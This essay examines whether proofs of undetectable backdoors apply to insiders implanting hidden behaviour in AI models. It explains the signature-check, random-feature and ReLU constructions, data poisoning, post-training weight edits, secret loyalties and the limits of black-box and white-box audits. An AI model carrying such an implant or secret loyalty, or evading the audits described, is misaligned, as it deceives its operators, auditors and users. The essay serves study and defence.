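# Do proofs of undetectable backdoors apply to what an insider would plant in an AI model?

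## The argument from undetectability theorems to insider implants

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when an input meets a secret condition. An input that meets the condition is a trigger, and the resulting behaviour is the payload. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a picture with a small patch in the corner, and the payload a wrong label. In a language model, the trigger may be a prompt containing an odd phrase, and the payload a line of insecure code. On all other inputs the model behaves as it would without the backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. Researchers have planted backdoors in their own test models since about 2017, and others have built detectors, but for years neither group could prove much about whether attackers or defenders would win.

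Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, whoever trains certain models can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. If this result applied to what an employee would plant in an AI company's model, the company's inspection would be bound to miss it. But the proofs cover particular constructions, and an employee who wants to corrupt a model has simpler ways of doing it.

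### The bank and the loan classifier

Goldwasser and her co-authors illustrate the danger with the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a provider they call Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank checks the classifier by counting its errors on past applications that it kept out of the training data.

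Snoogle, however, has built in a secret rule. For any application, it can work out a tiny change, such as to the last few digits of the amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service. The altered application is the trigger and the approval is the payload. The backdoor key is the secret information Snoogle uses to compute the change.

The bank's test has almost no chance of exposing this. If one application in a million met the secret condition, a bank that tested ten thousand applications would have about a 1% chance of including at least one, and even then it would probably see only a single wrong approval among the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The chance is far smaller in the cryptographic constructions. Blocking the triggers it learns about would not protect the bank either. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are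 Not Cryptographic*, points out that a defender can block a trigger that consists of one fixed word, but an attacker with a richer rule can produce a new trigger for each one blocked.

So far the bank has only tried the classifier out, which takes only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also read the model's architecture and all its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links each level of access to a reason for outsourcing. A company without machine-learning experts hands over its data, accepts whatever model comes back, and tests it by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A company that has the experts but lacks the computing power prescribes the architecture and training procedure, then examines the finished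 network closely.

The proofs apply to both companies, though not equally broadly. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in any classifier that an auditor with black-box access cannot detect. Their constructions for white-box access apply to simple networks with one hidden layer. In these constructions, the provider runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so giving the auditor the training data as well does not help detect the backdoor. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor.

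### Who counts as an insider, and where one can act

Snoogle is an outside supplier, whereas an insider has legitimate access to a model's data, training process or weights and misuses it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) include recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with a cause and people with a grudge. They pay special attention to executives, who can often override security controls, but also name junior engineers with hands-on access to training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds state actors, predicting that several will have covert access inside the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

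Most publicly known insider cases involve something other than an implant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists several alleged thefts of code and trade secrets. Its closest case to tampering is an intern who sabotaged model training by altering code, according to a Chinese news source cited by Reuters. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The alleged spying did not involve changing a model.

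Snoogle controls the whole of the training. An insider may control only a part of it, and it matters a great deal which part.

An insider could poison the training data, which means adding or altering examples so that ordinary training installs the backdoor. For instance, an insider who prepares data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, might add a few hundred examples in which a certain phrase always gets a certain answer. This insider doesn't need to touch the code and never sets a weight directly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes poisoning as an indirect influence that can leave separable signatures in the model's internal representations.

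Someone with access to the training code can add a malicious goal to the quantity that training minimises. A subtler option is to tamper with the random numbers. Training generally starts from randomly drawn weights, and someone who controls the random number generator can substitute draws that look random to everyone else but contain a pattern only they know. The white-box constructions in the 2022 paper use this method.

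An insider can also edit a model's weights after training. Microsoft researchers did this with a technique they named Lazarus, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes. They changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons without retraining, and the model passed standard safety evaluations. In one demonstration, a change of date triggered the backdoor, and the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code. An auditor who has the original weights can find such an edit by comparing them with the edited ones. Without the originals, according to Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

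The installation channel is the route by which the secret reaches the model. The main channels correspond to the three places above, though poisoning splits further, because an attacker can put the secret in the examples' labels or in their inputs.

### The argument in four premises

An implant is any hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model. The argument from the theorems to an insider's implant runs as follows.

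1. For some models, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test finds.
2. The model under inspection is of that kind.
3. The insider has the control that the construction needs.
4. That kind of backdoor serves the insider's aim.

Therefore a clean inspection does not rule out an implant.

Premise 1 is a mathematical result, as certain as the cryptographic assumptions it relies on. The other three premises are claims about a particular model and a particular person, and no proof settles them.

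Whether the model is of the right kind (premise 2) depends first on the auditor's access. If the auditor can only query the model, any classifier qualifies. If the auditor can read the weights, the proof in the 2022 paper requires a network whose random input weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the final layer. Training adjusts all the weights in modern deep networks, and Quanta Magazine notes that this could erase a pattern hidden in the starting values.

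Poisoning causes trouble for the argument's premise about control, which can be true of one insider and false of another. Kaneko classifies earlier work by installation channel and finds that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than the labels of poisoned data. An employee who can only relabel training examples therefore lacks the access the known constructions need, while one who runs the training job or can write to the stored weights may well have it.

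The loan backdoor suits a criminal who can get altered applications in front of the classifier and wants one fixed result, but some insiders would want something less specific. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a disposition that someone has intentionally given a model to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing it to operators, auditors or users. The loyalty may wait for a password, or the model may check every conversation for a chance to act on it. The resulting action may be fixed in advance or left to the model's judgement. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* says that the attacker specifies the behaviour in a standard backdoor, whereas in a secret loyalty the attacker specifies a goal and the model works out what serves it. A trigger that only a key-holder can compute is of little use if the model is meant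 to favour the actor in conversations where no key-holder is present. It could still serve as the password for a loyalty that stays dormant until someone activates it.

If the first three premises hold, the insider could have planted an undetectable backdoor, and that alone means a clean inspection can't rule one out. Premise 4 concerns the insider's aim, which affects how likely it is that anyone planted one.

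The conclusion is weak enough to be true even where the argument for it fails, because a test can miss an implant simply by being a poor test. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned language models of three sizes to favour a particular actor under narrow conditions, using no cryptography, and then tried a range of black-box auditing techniques on them. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model favoured, but stayed low overall. Monitoring the training dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples. A clean black-box audit of those models would therefore have been little evidence that they had no implant. The theorems add a case in which better tests would not help.

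### A limit on guarantees, or a forecast

People can read the theorems in two ways. On the limit reading, they show that no efficient examination of a finished model of the relevant kind can certify that it has no backdoor. On the forecast reading, they describe what real implants will look like, so a company should expect the backdoors its own staff plant to be undetectable.

The limit reading requires only that such a backdoor be possible. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar result for safety testing in general. It assumes that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret. A deployment environment that holds the secret can then trigger unsafe behaviour that no efficient evaluator without the secret can distinguish from safe behaviour with more than negligible advantage. In a related construction, choosing each query based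 on earlier answers does not help the evaluator, because the chance of hitting the trigger on any one query stays the same.

The forecast reading needs evidence about insiders, and most of the available evidence suggests they would use poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne rate poisoning of training data, during initial training or later fine-tuning, as the primary means of attack. They give direct changes to the weights lower priority because these are relatively easy to detect. Their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, and Lazarus is much more careful, so the ranking may not last. They do worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it in. The 2022 paper gives little support to a forecast of undetectable poisoning, because Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors planted through poisoned data would likely not be undetectable in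 their strong white-box sense.

A variation on the bank example shows how the limit can hold while the forecast fails. Suppose the bank trains its own classifier, a one-hidden-layer network of the type that the white-box proof covers, with random numbers from an honest source. A clerk who looks after the application records adds two hundred invented customers who all live on one street, have poor incomes and are marked "approve". The classifier learns to approve anyone who gives an address on that street. An auditor then takes fifty ordinary applications that the classifier refused, substitutes each of the city's five thousand streets in turn, and looks for a jump in approvals. This takes 250,000 queries, which is not many for a small network, and approvals jump for the clerk's street. The auditor might have found it sooner by reading the training records.

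None of this conflicts with the theorem. Even if the search had found nothing, the auditor could not have certified the network from its weights and training records, because someone might have drawn the random numbers from the tampered distribution, and the auditor could not have detected that from either. The forecast was wrong about this bank because the clerk never controlled the random numbers and used the means available.

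Poisoning can be harder to catch than the clerk's backdoor, which was easy to find because it was clumsy. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Someone who takes the theorems as a standing warning can also reply that the example assumes in advance who the insider is. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the same difficulty in a related problem, where the training process is the adversary. An adversary without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Limiting the insider to a clerk's powers is such a constraint, and it may be realistic for most people who handle training data but not for the engineer who maintains the random-number generator.

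## What the theorems mean by undetectable

Engineers often call a backdoor undetectable when the detectors they tried did not find it. Cryptographers use a stricter definition, and its exact terms determine whether their theorems cover an insider's implant.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor with three procedures. Train, the honest one, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. Backdoor, the dishonest one, also takes labelled examples but returns a classifier and a secret key. Activate takes the key and an input, and returns another input, within a fixed distance of the first, that the backdoored classifier puts in the opposite class. Snoogle runs Backdoor, gives the bank the classifier, keeps the key, and runs Activate for every customer who pays. Activate has to work on every input in some stated set, such as all refused applications.

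The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell classifiers made by Backdoor from classifiers made by Train. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different classifiers. The auditor receives one classifier and has to guess which procedure made it, without a backdoor-free copy to compare it with.

Undetectability is therefore a relation between two procedures, not a property of a single file of weights. Whether a backdoor is undetectable may change if the honest procedure changes. A circuit for checking digital signatures would stand out in an ordinary loan classifier, but not if every honest classifier contained one.

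The definition doesn't specify how Backdoor works. In the bank clerk's case, Backdoor consisted of the invented customers followed by the bank's own honest training run. The key was the name of the customers' street, and Activate wrote that street into a refused application. Poisoning therefore fits the form of the definition, but the clerk's backdoor failed the undetectability condition. A secret loyalty that needs no password fits less well, because nobody alters an input to trigger it and so it has no Activate. One can still ask whether a test can tell the disloyal model from honest ones.

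### Advantage

A distinguisher is any procedure that tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its advantage is the absolute difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model) |

A distinguisher that flags every model has an advantage of 0, and so does one that tosses a coin.

Suppose an auditor receives 500 backdoored and 500 clean models, and her test flags 300 of the backdoored ones and 250 of the clean ones. The test's advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. She classifies 300 backdoored models and 250 clean ones correctly, which is 55% of the total, compared with the 50% she would expect from guessing. With equal numbers of each kind, an auditor whose test has advantage *a* is right with probability (1 + *a*)/2.

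Another test might flag 50 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. Its advantage is also 0.1, and the auditor is again right about 550 models, but now every flagged model is backdoored. A test with a small advantage can therefore sometimes identify a backdoored model with certainty. A tiny enough advantage rules out both kinds of success, because a test that never flags a clean model flags a backdoored one with a probability no greater than its advantage.

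In the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, the advantage is negligible. The attacker chooses a number *n*, called the security parameter, which determines how long the secrets are. A quantity is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually stays below the inverse of any given polynomial, such as 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or 1/*n*¹⁰⁰⁰. Thus 1/2ⁿ is negligible and 1/√*n* is not.

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for black-box and white-box distinguishers. They also define a weaker variant in which the auditor sees only averages, such as the error rate over the population of inputs. The bank's check on past applications was this kind of audit.

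### The order of the quantifiers

The black-box theorem has this form:

*For every* training procedure, *there is* a backdoor such that, *for every* efficient distinguisher, the advantage is negligible.

The attacker picks the backdoor before anyone picks the distinguisher. "Every efficient distinguisher" therefore includes those written by people who have read the attacker's code and know everything about the method except the key, so publishing the attack does not help the auditor.

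Swapping the last two parts gives a much weaker claim, that for every distinguisher there is some backdoor it misses. That would describe an arms race, in which the attacker studies the current detector and works around it, and the defender then builds a better one. Most experimental work on backdoors has followed this pattern, and it doesn't show that the defender must lose.

Not every backdoor defeats every distinguisher. Goldwasser and colleagues give a counterexample as a warm-up to their main construction. They divide the input's coordinates into *n* groups and choose a secret bit for each group. The backdoor fires when, in every group, the parity of the number of non-negative coordinates matches the secret bit. A given input meets all *n* conditions with probability 1/2ⁿ, so an auditor who only sends queries will almost never trigger the backdoor. The attacker can trigger it with any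 input by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. But an auditor who reads the network's structure can see the extra circuit and can then use the backdoor herself.

The theorems are worst-case in that they concern the hardest backdoor the auditor could face and don't rule out that she could easily find others. The argument from the theorems therefore needs a separate premise about the insider's control. The theorems for white-box access are also less general, because their proofs start from one particular training procedure rather than from every one.

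Experiments can test only a few distinguishers. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of the white-box constructions with standard Python libraries. They ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and none found a difference between the backdoored and clean models. As a check, they also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This suggests that the tests don't give false positives, but showing that they can detect a backdoor would require running them on one already known to be detectable. The researchers also didn't test an adversary who chooses each query based on earlier answers. The proof covers such an adversary if the parameters are large enough.

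### Efficient tests and unlimited ones

The limit to efficient tests matters because an auditor with unlimited time could often find a backdoor by trying every possible key. A backdoor that is hidden only from efficient tests is called computationally undetectable. It stays hidden only if an unproven assumption holds, for example that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no fast solution. If someone found a fast solution, backdoors in models already in use could become detectable.

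A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited computing time can do little better than guessing at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The largest advantage any test could have equals the total variation distance between the clean and the backdoored models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that such backdoors can be planted in networks that meet certain conditions. The first layer must be a table of random numbers with far fewer rows (*m*) than columns (*n*), and training must leave it unchanged. The later layers must roughly preserve distances.

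Their attacker picks a secret list of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and draws the first layer's weights so that the weighted sum of the list is close to zero in every row. Adding the list to an input is a large change, but it barely affects the output. The loan example has the reverse effect, since Snoogle's tiny change to the input flips the decision.

Planting the backdoor makes the weights slightly smaller on average. In a clean first layer, the squares of all the weights add up to *mn* on average. Each row of a planted layer has almost no component in the secret direction, which lowers its sum of squares by about 1 and the layer's total to about *mn* − *m*. The total for clean layers has a standard deviation of √(2*mn*), so planted layers are lower by about *m*/√(2*mn*), or √(*m*/(2*n*)), standard deviations. An auditor who adds up the squares and compares the total with a cut-off gains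 an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*). Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, however long it runs, can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

That advantage shrinks toward zero as *n* grows relative to *m*, but it is not negligible. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor with one model, because an advantage of 0.01 makes her right 50.5% of the time. It matters if she can examine many independently trained models from a supplier who has backdoored either all of them or none. With an advantage of 0.01, roughly ten thousand models would usually be enough to tell which, whereas no realistic number would be enough if the advantage were negligible.

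Each guarantee is stronger than the other in some respects. The result of Bogdanov and colleagues holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, and it needs an assumption only to show that outsiders cannot find such pairs of inputs, not to show undetectability. The white-box result of 2022 needs an assumption to show undetectability, but it leaves the efficient auditor with a far smaller advantage.

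### From growing *n* to one model

All these guarantees are asymptotic, which means they describe what happens as the parameters grow, but a company has one model of one size. An advantage could equal 1 for every *n* up to a million and 1/2ⁿ after that, and it would still count as negligible. Collins and colleagues compare the situation to factoring, which is hard in general even though a computer factors small numbers quickly. Their inputs had at most 128 coordinates, and the key altered at most 40 of them. They warn that their results don't show these sizes to be cryptographically meaningful.

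A guarantee about one model needs actual numbers. For example, the guarantee might be that no test running for fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps gains an advantage above one in a million on networks of a given size. To get these numbers, someone has to choose the parameters and estimate how fast the best known attacks run, as cryptographers do when they recommend key lengths.

The demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer of 256 rows and 784 columns. They left the total variation distance at particular sizes to future work, but their weight test gives a lower bound on it. At this size, planting lowers the sum of the squared weights by about 256, and the standard deviation is about 634. A cut-off halfway between the two averages has an advantage of about 0.16, so an auditor who just adds up the squared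 weights is right 58% of the time. That is weak evidence about any one network, but the advantage is well above zero. It would shrink if the first layer had more columns and the same number of rows.

### Five properties that come apart

People sometimes use "undetectable" for a whole family of properties that a backdoor can have separately:

- undetectable: no distinguisher of a stated kind gains more than a stated small advantage;
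- unelicitable: nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that sets the backdoor off;
- non-replicable: seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones;
- impossible to reconstruct: nobody without the key can recover the secret;
- impossible to remove: nobody can disable the backdoor without ruining the model.

Usage varies between authors. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, calls a backdoor "non-replicable" when it is hard to find a triggered input given only the model. Here, "unelicitable" means the same thing.

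Goldwasser and colleagues build one backdoor from a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and if so it gives the output the attacker wants. An auditor who can only send queries cannot detect this, but one who reads the weights may well find the checking circuit, since the construction is not designed to hide it. She then knows that the model has a backdoor and which inputs trigger it, but the backdoor is still unelicitable, because producing such an input would mean forging a signature. Searching for triggers would be futile, but she has good reason to reject the model.

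Goldwasser and colleagues hide a white-box backdoor in a network's random features. No efficient test can find it in the weights, but the key gives its holder no exclusive power. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that someone without the key can efficiently produce altered inputs stronger than the key-holder's. This doesn't expose the backdoor, because if the outsider's method succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored networks than on clean ones, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the proof rules out. An auditor could therefore flip the network's decisions at will and still not know whether it had a backdoor.

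The same backdoor is easy to replicate. Activate always adds the key itself to the input, so anyone who sees both a customer's original application and the altered one can recover the key by subtraction and use it on any other application. Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use of one fixed offset could also leave a pattern in stored input logs, which an investigator might notice even without the originals. The theorem concerns the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable from those logs.

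Signatures prevent this kind of copying. Goldwasser and colleagues let a would-be copier choose any number of inputs and see their triggered versions, and require that she do no better at making new ones than someone who has only the model. The comparison is necessary because many classifiers misclassify some naturally occurring inputs after a small change, even without a backdoor. Their definition still allows replay. A customer who obtains someone else's altered application can resubmit it, but cannot use it to trigger the backdoor with her own. In 2022 they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

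Whether an auditor can reconstruct a backdoor depends on what counts as the secret. In the signature backdoor, she can read the whole rule from the weights without learning the signing key. In the random-feature backdoor, she cannot recover the key from the weights. If she could, she could check it against them and so detect the backdoor, which would contradict the proof that it is undetectable.

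That reasoning fails for the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, because clean first layers also contain lists of +1s and −1s that almost cancel. An auditor with unlimited time could find one and learn nothing about whether anyone had planted it. But nobody knows an efficient way to find such lists, so a person who can produce one very probably planted it, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the list as proof of who trained a model. If an attacker makes the cancellation too exact, the planted list stands out, and a standard lattice algorithm called LLL can recover it. In their experiments with up to 50 columns, LLL failed unless the cancellation was very close. With 50 columns and 15 rows, it failed until the remainder shrank to roughly one part in 100,000 of the usual size.

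Whether a backdoor can be removed is a separate question from whether it can be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same and further training by gradient descent changes nothing. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the error. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that no such change has any effect, so every adjustment is zero. A backdoor inside it would survive any amount of fine-tuning by this method. It would be conspicuous, though, because an engineer who tried to fine-tune the network would see that no weight moved.

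The owner can also change the inputs instead of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This works if the noise is considerably larger than the change Activate makes, but more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives it. Choi and Wu describe a simpler defence against the signature backdoor, which is to overwrite the coordinates that carry the signature before the input reaches the model. If Snoogle's trigger were in the last two digits of the loan amount, the bank could disable the backdoor by rounding every amount to the nearest hundred, even if it didn't know the backdoor existed.

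## The first constructions and the control they require

Goldwasser and colleagues give three constructions. The first needs control over the finished model, and the other two need control only over the random numbers used in training. None of them alters the training data.

### A signature check beside the classifier

The first construction starts from a finished classifier *h* whose inputs are strings of bits. The planter generates a key pair for a signature scheme and treats every input as three parts: a message *w*, a single bit *y*, and a block *s* as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier follows two rules:

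- if *s* is a valid signature on *w* and *y*, output +1 when *y* is 0 and −1 when *y* is 1;
- otherwise, output whatever *h* outputs.

To trigger the backdoor, the key-holder keeps *w* unchanged, sets *y* to the answer she wants, signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature into *s*. If signatures are *n* bits long, this changes at most *n* + 1 bits.

The two classifiers agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so an auditor who only sends queries gets the same answers from both until a query happens to contain a valid signature. Suppose she had a method that told them apart noticeably better than guessing. A forger could run her method, answer each query himself using *h* and the public checking key, and watch for a valid signature. He would see one noticeably often, and so would forge a signature without the signing key, which a secure scheme rules out. Choosing each query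 based on earlier answers doesn't help the auditor, because the forger can answer those queries too.

Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all of modern cryptography also depends on one-way functions existing, so this is the safest assumption of the three.

A similar argument shows that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help a copier. Someone who has only the model can replace the checking key inside it with her own, sign as many examples as she likes, and give them to the copier. He cannot produce a new signed input, because he would have to forge a signature. If he succeeds anyway, he must be exploiting an ordinary weakness of the classifier, which he could have done without the examples.

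To put the check into a neural network, the planter writes the verification procedure as a circuit of logic gates and turns each gate into neurons. This block runs beside the original network, and a switch at the end passes on either the original answer or the one the planter chose. An auditor who can read the weights and traces the connections can find a block with exact, hand-set weights that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check certain lattice-based signatures, so the block need not make a deep network deeper. They expect such a network to look more natural, but they have no proof that it is undetectable.

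The planter needs write access to the finished model and the freedom to add neurons, but doesn't need training data or a role in training. An employee who packages models for release could therefore plant the backdoor, but not one who prepares data. Later fine-tuning by colleagues would usually leave the signature-checking block intact. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the check fails on every training example, and with common activation functions the gradient for the block's weights is then zero.

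The claim about "any classifier" holds only if the input has room for the signature. Signatures in the widely used Ed25519 scheme are 512 bits long. Five loan fields stored as 64-bit numbers hold 320 bits, so Snoogle would need a longer form or a shorter signature. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has 784 pixels, whose lowest bits could carry the signature without visibly changing the picture.

### Random features and tampered random numbers

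The second construction withstands an auditor who reads everything. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, in which unit *i* computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the input's coordinates, weighted by the entries of gᵢ. The training program draws those entries from a standard normal distribution and the shift bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then keeps both fixed and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The decision is the sign of the sum of wᵢφᵢ(x) over all units.

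The planter chooses a secret vector, the key, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding the key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.10 turns, or 36°, the unit outputs cos 36°, about 0.81. If ⟨g, key⟩ is 3.5, the altered input gives 3.60 turns, which is three full turns plus 216°, and the unit outputs about −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the decision flips.

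This works for any output weights, as long as the sum isn't too close to zero to begin with. The planter therefore doesn't need to know anything about the data, and can leave the training of the output weights to an honest program, even one designed to make the classifier robust.

Treating each gᵢ as a point in space shows why the weights don't reveal the backdoor. Honest draws form a round cloud. Planted draws form a cloud that looks round from almost every side but consists of thin parallel layers stacked along the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In the proof, a key that touches *d* coordinates has length 2√*d*, which puts the layers 1/(2√*d*) apart. For *d* = 100, the spacing is a twentieth of a standard deviation. An auditor who knew the key's direction would see the layers. But the cloud's spread along the key is almost exactly the same as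 in any other direction, so an auditor who doesn't know the key can't find it by looking for a direction of unusual spread.

This assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021, is hard to solve. The solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a vector of normal random numbers and *z* lies between 0 and 1, and must tell which of two cases produced them. In the first, every *z* is uniformly random. In the second, *z* is the fractional part of γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ plus a little noise, where *s* is a secret direction and γ is a scaling factor, both fixed. Keeping only the vectors *y* whose *z* is close to ½ produces the pancakes.

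Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers depend on similar beliefs. Collins and colleagues note that later work also based the hardness of CLWE on classical lattice assumptions.

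An auditor who can tell backdoored networks from clean ones can also solve CLWE. Given a batch of vectors that are either all normal draws or all pancakes, someone can use them as the first layer of a network, train the output weights honestly, and give the network to the auditor. Her verdict then shows which kind of batch it was. The argument holds even if she sees the training data and every first-layer draw.

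The planter has to control only the random number generator. Even if the provider proves cryptographically that it ran the right program on the right data, the network could still have a backdoor unless the proof also covers the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the provider proves that they were drawn honestly, or several parties generate them jointly. A company could get much the same protection by computing every draw from an agreed seed with a standard generator. An auditor could then rerun the generator and compare its output with the draws used. The theorem doesn't cover this check, because it assumes an auditor who has the draws but no seed.

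The planter can also confine the key to about D^(1/c) of the input's *D* coordinates, for any whole number *c*. With *D* = 10,000 and *c* = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates. The other 9,900 weights in each gᵢ are ordinary noise, so the security of the backdoor comes from a problem in 100 dimensions. The asymptotic theorem still holds, because √*D* grows with *D*. But in a network of fixed size, changing fewer coordinates makes the trigger less conspicuous and the auditor's problem easier.

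### A hidden direction in a ReLU network

The third construction replaces the cosines with ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The planter picks a secret direction *v* of length 1 with few non-zero coordinates, and again draws the first-layer weights at random. The weights have variance 1 + θ along *v*, where θ is a small positive number, and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to *v*.

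For an input *x* with no component along *v*, the weighted sums across the hidden units of a clean network have variance |x|². Adding λ*v* to the input raises this variance to |x|² + λ² in the clean network and to |x|² + (1 + θ)λ² in the planted one. The average output of ReLU units grows with the spread of their weighted sums, so the hidden layer becomes more active. If the output layer averages the units and compares the result with a threshold, the key-holder can push an input over that threshold. This payload only pushes the average upward, whereas the random-feature key reverses the decision in either direction.

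Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the direction in which a set of points varies most. Given many more hidden units than input coordinates, PCA would find *v*, so the planter keeps θ small enough that chance variation in other directions hides the variation along *v*. Because *v* is sparse, the auditor could still examine every small set of coordinates separately, but there are too many sets to check. The Sparse PCA assumption is that no efficient method can tell such planted samples from ordinary ones.

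Berthet and Rigollet supported it in 2013 by showing that an efficient method would also solve the planted clique problem. In that problem, the solver has to decide whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of vertices in a large random graph.

The lattice assumption is stronger evidence of undetectability than the planted clique assumption. Anyone who could detect the random-feature backdoor could solve the lattice problem for every lattice, including the hardest. The planted clique assumption concerns only typical random graphs, and a known search solves the problem in roughly n^(log n) steps for a graph with *n* vertices, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Collins and colleagues call the ReLU construction preliminary, though Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that uses Sparse PCA to backdoor pre-trained image classifiers.

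| | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model class | Any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature | One hidden layer of cosine units, with a random first layer that training leaves fixed | One hidden layer of ReLU units, with a random first layer |
| What the planter must control | The finished model, including its architecture | The random draws for the first layer | The random draws for the first layer |
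| Auditor's access | Queries only | Architecture, all weights and training data | Architecture, all weights and training data |
| Hardness assumption | One-way functions exist | CLWE, which follows from worst-case lattice problems | Sparse PCA, which follows from planted clique |
| Payload | Any output the key-holder chooses | The opposite of the normal decision | A higher output |

### The remark about poisoning

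An insider who can only add or relabel training examples controls nothing in the table's second row. Goldwasser and colleagues take existing spectral defences to suggest that such poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable".

A spectral defence, such as the one Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, runs the training examples through the model and records the activations. It then looks for a direction in which a few examples lie far from the rest, as poisoned examples often do.

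Poisoning is the method available to most insiders, and the people who proved the theorems doubt that it can produce the undetectable backdoors the theorems describe.

However, the concession covers only white-box undetectability, so it doesn't help an auditor who can only send queries. It also depends on experiments with particular attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for calling backdoors undetectable when they had only evaded existing detectors. Inferring that poisoning is detectable because detectors have caught existing attacks is no more reliable, so the hedges "suggest" and "likely" are appropriate.

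In 2021, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built backdoors by hand, adjusting individual weights to avoid the artefacts that detectors look for. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it plausible that some of these methods produce undetectable backdoors in the formal sense, but nobody had proved this when they wrote.

### Building the random-feature backdoor

Collins and colleagues found that the random-feature construction doesn't need specialised cryptographic software. In their main experiment, the input had 64 coordinates, the hidden layer had 1,200 units and the key touched ten coordinates. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. Neither is a good classifier, so the experiment shows that the backdoor can be planted but doesn't test it in a model that anyone would deploy.

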